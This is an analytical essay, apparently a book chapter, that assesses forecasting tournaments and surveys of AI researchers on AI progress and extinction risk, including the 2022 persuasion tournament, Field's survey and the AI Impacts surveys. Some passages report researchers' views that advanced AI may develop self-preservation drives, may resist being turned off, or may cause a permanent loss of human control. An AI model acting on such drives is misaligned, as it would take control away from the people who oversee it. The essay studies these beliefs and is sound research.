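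These remarks, which make the pioneers look like poor forecasters, are a biased sample of their predictions. People repeat the radiologist story because it is funny. If someone made 100 predictions and got 90 right, journalists would quote the ten embarrassing ones. The pioneers were also right about the most important prediction of their careers, that large neural networks would work. To test forecasters fairly, researchers have to fix the questions in advance, ask everyone for probabilities and count every answer.

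### Political specialists and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran such a test on political experts. Starting in the 1980s, he collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that specialists forecast little better inside their specialty than well-informed people outside it. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat nearly all of them. The experts whom journalists consulted most were also more overconfident than the rest, and the same may be true of the widely quoted "godfathers of AI".

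Tetlock later helped to run the forecasting tournaments that identified superforecasters. It isn't clear that superforecasters beat specialists, though people often say they do. A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the main study behind this claim combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

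AI researchers might forecast better than political commentators, because experiments give them quick feedback on part of their subject. Only a forecasting tournament on AI could show whether that feedback helps.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or threats to humanity in general. They answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century.

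Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams within their own group, and then in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, where they tried to persuade each other. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers paid for accuracy on short-run questions. They couldn't do that for questions about 2100, so they paid participants for predicting each other's answers. That rewards knowing what others think, which is useful only if the others are roughly right.

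The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the gap was wider on AI than on any other threat and that almost no one changed their view. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

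Neither median represents the people who build AI. Analysts chose the experts based on publications and work history, without considering whether they had trained a large model. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so more of the experts had probably been worried about AI beforehand. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed were probably unusually interested in catastrophic risks.

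Several participants were unimpressed. In comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one said that he had counted as a superforecaster without really being one, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. A biologist admitted to copying other people's forecasts on AI. Another participant thought that most people worried about AI there had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. These are a few people's recollections, but they make it hard to treat the result as a comparison of deep AI knowledge with pure forecasting skill.

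The organisers' wording of a question could also greatly affect the answers. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Experts' and superforecasters' answers would probably change less, though nobody in the tournament checked.

### What happened to the near-term forecasts

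By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
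| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so much more. The size of the experts' lead depends on how much separate evidence the four results provide. On each one, the experts had given the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, we could multiply the four ratios:

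2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The evidence would then favour the experts' picture of AI progress by 65 to 1. But the results aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models produced all of them. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The true ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

The climate questions suggest that the experts' lead on AI may come from a general tendency to expect fast progress. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts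 more accurate in AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate in climate technology, where it was slow. Someone who always expects technology to move quickly would have had much the same record without understanding either field.

Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. Both were far more accurate than members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned things that change slowly or events unlikely to happen. The median of everyone's forecasts also didn't beat the trend rule, but it was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which is a reason to prefer a broad group's forecast of AI progress to Hinton's or LeCun's alone.

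The institute also tested whether the most accurate forecasters on the short-run questions were more or less worried about extinction, and found no meaningful link. So even if Hinton or LeCun had a perfect record of predicting AI progress, the tournament gives no reason to think that this would make his view of extinction more reliable.

### A panel that keeps falling behind

In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made up of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than that predicted by heads of AI companies, who warn that superintelligence is imminent. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came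 from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert seems to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

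One reader of that post was less impressed, because GPT-5.2 had solved five problems from a set of only 15. When the survey opened, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Scores on so few problems are very noisy. A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. If five companies each had such a model, and their luck were independent, the best of the five would reach 33% about 59% of the time. So the score shows that the experts were too cautious, but not that AI had made five years of progress in a few weeks.

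In the spring of 2026, AI again progressed faster than experts expected, this time on METR's time horizon. This is the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added Mythos to its chart at 3.1 hours.

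The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives 2030 as the median expert's date for an eight-hour horizon. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the horizon doubled only once a year, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Reaching it in 2030 would mean each doubling took about three years. That could happen if progress stalls, but it would be a sharp change from a year in which the horizon had already doubled by May.

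Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours on METR's measure by 2028, two years before the experts did. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel twice used Nate Silver's ten-point scale to rate how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had been clearly less surprised by AI. By 2026 the superforecasters had nearly caught up, and they had overtaken the experts on METR's measure, apparently without building AI systems themselves. Some of the experts' early lead may have come from paying attention to AI before other people did.

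Not all of the panel's experts train AI models, so their mistakes don't show that the people who do make the same ones. AI Impacts' surveys of machine learning researchers come closer to asking those people as a group. Even if the results so far favour the faster forecasts of AI company heads, as those heads could claim, a result of 33% against a forecast of 14% can show that the forecast was too slow without showing that superintelligence is about to arrive.

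### What a good score on progress is worth

These scores bear on catastrophe in one way, because a person who has repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress deserves less trust when he says there is plenty of time. That counts against LeCun's doubts about language models and against the older views of Hinton and Bengio, which they have given up.

In the institute's 2023 follow-up, the sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100 at about 0.1%. The organisers also asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, which included large falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction. On that question, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Many of the sceptics therefore thought that AI could go badly wrong, but not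 soon.

Correcting people's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive still wouldn't make them agree on the risk of extinction. In a survey during the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at roughly 0.2%. Their median rose to 1% when they had to assume that AGI or something similarly powerful would arrive by 2070, but the experts' figure was 3% even without that assumption. Benchmark scores can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it.

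The tournament's questions also missed part of the danger. They covered extinction and disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but not a permanent loss of control over the future that leaves most people alive, which is what Bengio mostly warns about. The panel's later survey on catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, again covered AI killing more than 10% of the world's population. This choice is understandable for a forecasting exercise, because it is much easier to count deaths than to agree on when people have lost control.

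Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that existential risks are poorly suited to forecasting contests, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will again have been more accurate about the speed of AI, though both groups will have thought the event very unlikely.

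## What machine learning researchers know and believe about AI risk

A person can build a whole career in machine learning without reading a single argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Severin Field tried to find out how common this is while he was on a fellowship in Cambridge for people who study AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had worked or published in AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.)

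Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, one of the biggest machine learning conferences, and about 10% answered. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, and 9.3% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from Field's own fellowship.

### What they had heard of

Field asked how well people knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. This is the share who had never heard of each one or had only heard of it:

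| Concept | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (getting AI to pursue what people want) | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals seeking the same means) | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% | 80% |
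| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples) | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields (a way to model variables that depend on their neighbours) | 41% | 44% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't fit these figures. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16% must have known a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the name.

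Researchers can know an idea without knowing its name. More than two in five respondents were unfamiliar with the term empirical risk minimisation, a formal name for roughly what people do whenever they train a network. And 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so quite a few of them presumably held the view without knowing the term. The table is good evidence that most machine learning researchers haven't read the safety literature, but weaker evidence that they have never thought about its main claims.

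### Tools and agents

Field also asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Those who thought that catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn them off if they behave badly. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the beliefs that self-preservation will emerge in AIs and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

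The clusters are tendencies, and not every researcher belongs to one. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, a threshold at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. LeCun fits neither cluster neatly, because he wants to build machines that have goals and still expects people to control them.

Safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These averages come from very few people. If seven people each give a whole number, their average has to be a whole number of sevenths. All nine of Field's averages for safety researchers have that form (1.57 is 11/7), so there were very probably only seven safety researchers. By the same reasoning, there were 14 people from industry, too few to show that people in industry are less worried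 than academics. The gap between safety researchers and academics is still more than three times what chance would typically produce, but seven people, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent safety researchers as a whole.

The groups also disagreed about whether existing machine learning methods can produce AGI. Only 27% of all respondents agreed that they can, so LeCun's doubts about today's approach are not unusual among researchers like these. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 on that statement and academics 2.40. Part of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how far current methods will go.

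Field's respondents seem less divided on whether to take catastrophe seriously. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. Since these figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that the risks are exaggerated and that researchers should still be concerned about them.

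### Does ignorance make people calm?

People who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, the lack of worry among many AI builders is weak evidence that AI is safe, because they have never encountered the arguments that it is dangerous.

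But the pattern would look the same if the worry came first. People who already fear AI go into safety research or read about it in their spare time, and they learn its vocabulary there. Few people learn a term like "coherent extrapolated volition" without seeking out the subject. Field recruited most of his safety researchers from a fellowship that attracts people who already fear AI, so this explanation is hard to dismiss.

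A sceptic could reverse Field's argument, though I don't think the reversed version is strong. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with some of the machine learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. LeCun could say that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works, and Field's data would support him in much the same way. But a handful of people's knowledge of one rather old-fashioned technique is weak evidence of whether they understand the systems of 2026.

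In a small experiment, Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts and compared their views before and after reading it. One text was Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, and another, a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction, served as the baseline. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, because each text took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text.

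A better experiment would start with machine learning students who haven't yet chosen a specialty. Researchers would record their views, then randomly assign half of them to a serious course on the arguments about AI catastrophe, including the best objections. The other half would take an equally long course on another topic, such as privacy. A year or two later, the researchers would record everyone's views again and see who had gone into safety research.

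If ignorance explains low concern, the students who took the course on catastrophe should end up more worried than the others. If selection explains it, the two groups should end up about equally worried, and the students who went into safety research should be those who were worried at the start. Both could be partly true. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a point on Field's scale, where the typical spread of answers is 1.19 points, the experiment would need about

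2 × (2.8 × 1.19 / 0.5)² ≈ 89 people

in each group. (The 2.8 comes from the usual standards for statistical significance.) That is affordable. Even then, a course that made students more worried would show only that the arguments are persuasive, not that they are right.

### What thousands of researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a much larger group since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 round, which was answered by 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. That outcome is close to AI catastrophe, but the answers don't separate extinction from disempowerment.

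Researchers answered the next round in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

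The doubling of the median makes the change in respondents' answers look larger than it was. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until just over half of the answers are 10% or higher, then jump to 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents had already answered at least 10%, depending on the question. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Hinton's 10% matches the typical researcher's estimate, though his covered a single decade and the survey set no deadline. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

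### How much the answers depend on the question

AI Impacts asks researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. In the 2024 round, researchers put a 50% chance on the first by 2042 and on the second by 2098. These answers seem inconsistent, because an occupation is made of tasks and so the second date shouldn't be much later than the first.

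The format of the question also affects researchers' forecasts, which wouldn't happen if we asked astronomers for the date of the next solar eclipse. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task, and their answers implied 17 years. The other half gave the chance for particular years, and their answers implied 34 years.

The extinction question has a similar problem. AI Impacts asked a general version, a version limited to extinction caused by people failing to control AI, and a version limited to the next 100 years. Neither narrower outcome can be more likely than the general one, which includes both. But in 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for one of the narrower ones. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the respondents can't all have been working from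 a settled estimate.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the framing of the 2023 survey. He thought that many questions came from the perspective of people who already fear catastrophe, and that some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The second complaint is fair for the question on how good or bad the results of such machines would be, but it doesn't apply to the three extinction questions. Those ask about "future AI advances" or future advanced systems without assuming that machines will outdo people at everything, so someone who thinks such machines are impossible could answer 0%.

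Asking about extinction may itself raise people's estimates, because someone who has never considered the matter may feel that 0% is arrogant and 5% is modest. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that someone whose real guess is one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave far higher figures, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. This deals with the difficulty of expressing tiny probabilities better than it deals with the possibility that people answer 5% to seem modest.

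### Who answers, and how much they have thought about it

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part, and about 10% did in the next round. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried the field is. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by writing to every author it can find, paying participants (typically $50), and saying in the invitation only that the survey is about the future of AI progress. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people could have quit because of the questions about extinction.

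We can also work out how much bias it would take to change the picture. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as everyone else. They made up 51% of the respondents in the latest round, so among all the researchers invited the odds would be

(51 / 49) / 2 ≈ 0.52,

which is a share of about 34%. A third of the field would be a smaller headline, but it would still contradict LeCun's suggestion that people who build AI are rarely frightened by it.

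AI Impacts' best defence of its 5% median is that worried activists didn't produce it. In 2023 it asked respondents how much they had thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who said "a little" or "very little", which could mean not remembering ever having thought about it, also had a median of 5%. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, their answer doesn't come from special knowledge of it. The survey is good evidence of what researchers will say when asked about the risk, but poor evidence about the risk itself.

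The AI Impacts survey is also evidence against Field's explanation of low concern. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so thinking about it seems to make people slightly more worried at most. The two measures differ, since AI Impacts asked how much people had thought about the subject and Field tested whether they knew its vocabulary, but the result is still some reason to doubt that the safety literature would convert most sceptics.

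If advancing AI gave people insight into its future, we might expect the most accomplished researchers to answer differently from the rest. In the 2016 round, neither citation counts nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence, but where they had studied did. Grace and colleagues report that people who took their first degree in Asia expected it significantly sooner than people who took theirs in North America, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts adds that in 2023 those who had studied in Asia also had higher median estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment. An undergraduate education in Asia seems unlikely to reveal when human-level AI will arrive, so culture or the local mood probably explains more of this difference than expertise does.

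### When nobody mentions extinction first

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers. In response to an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts criticises the survey for its 4% response rate and for leaving out a fifth of the completed answers. These weaknesses probably don't explain the gap between this 3% and the 51% who gave AI catastrophe at least a 10% chance.

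An open question measures what comes to mind first, and people have room to name only one or two worries. A closed question measures what they think of something once it is put to them. After the 2008 American election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of options, 58% chose it, and when there was no list, 35% mentioned it. Similarly, most homeowners would mention money or their children if asked what worries them, even though they also insure against fire every year.

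AI Impacts' respondents also put other risks ahead of extinction. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents split almost evenly on the pace of development: 34% would be most optimistic if it went faster, 34% if it went slower, and 29% if it stayed the same. The two surveys agree fairly well if we interpret them as showing that many researchers admit catastrophe is a danger but few dwell on it.

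### Choosing the experts

Every survey so far has mostly counted people as experts because they do research on AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead found 272 people in 37 countries who knew about "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms associated with artificial intelligence". They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025.

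The results were much more alarming. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the panel's average chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10% if companies and governments carried on as they were. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

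Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of sum, because the panel didn't estimate a combined probability and the risks probably go together.

Much of the difference comes from the definition of "catastrophic", which here meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. A cyberattack could cost that much without threatening humanity's future. So the panel's 21.5% and AI Impacts' 10% are estimates of different things, and it would be a mistake to quote the Delphi figures as the chance of extinction.

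Saeri and colleagues say that the way experts were selected may also have raised the estimates, because those who put themselves forward for such a survey may be more concerned than most, and because experts rated only the risks they specialise in. They traced 163 of the 272 experts to invitations and nominations by colleagues. The others came through a public form, where people could nominate themselves, or through professional networks. Specialists know far more about a risk than other researchers do, but working on it every day may make it seem more likely than it is.

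An even simpler kind of selection, choosing to attend an event on AI catastrophe, can have a bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at one such event at Harvard almost the same question as AI Impacts had asked researchers. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%.

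The researchers who train the most advanced models are the hardest to survey. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably includes too few of them, because the leading companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from such companies and from universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were, whereas LeCun's claim that the people who build AI are calm about it would lead us to expect the reverse.

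SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety staff are overrepresented. An anonymous survey of everyone who works on pretraining at the three companies would be better evidence than all 12 interviews, but only the companies have the list of names.
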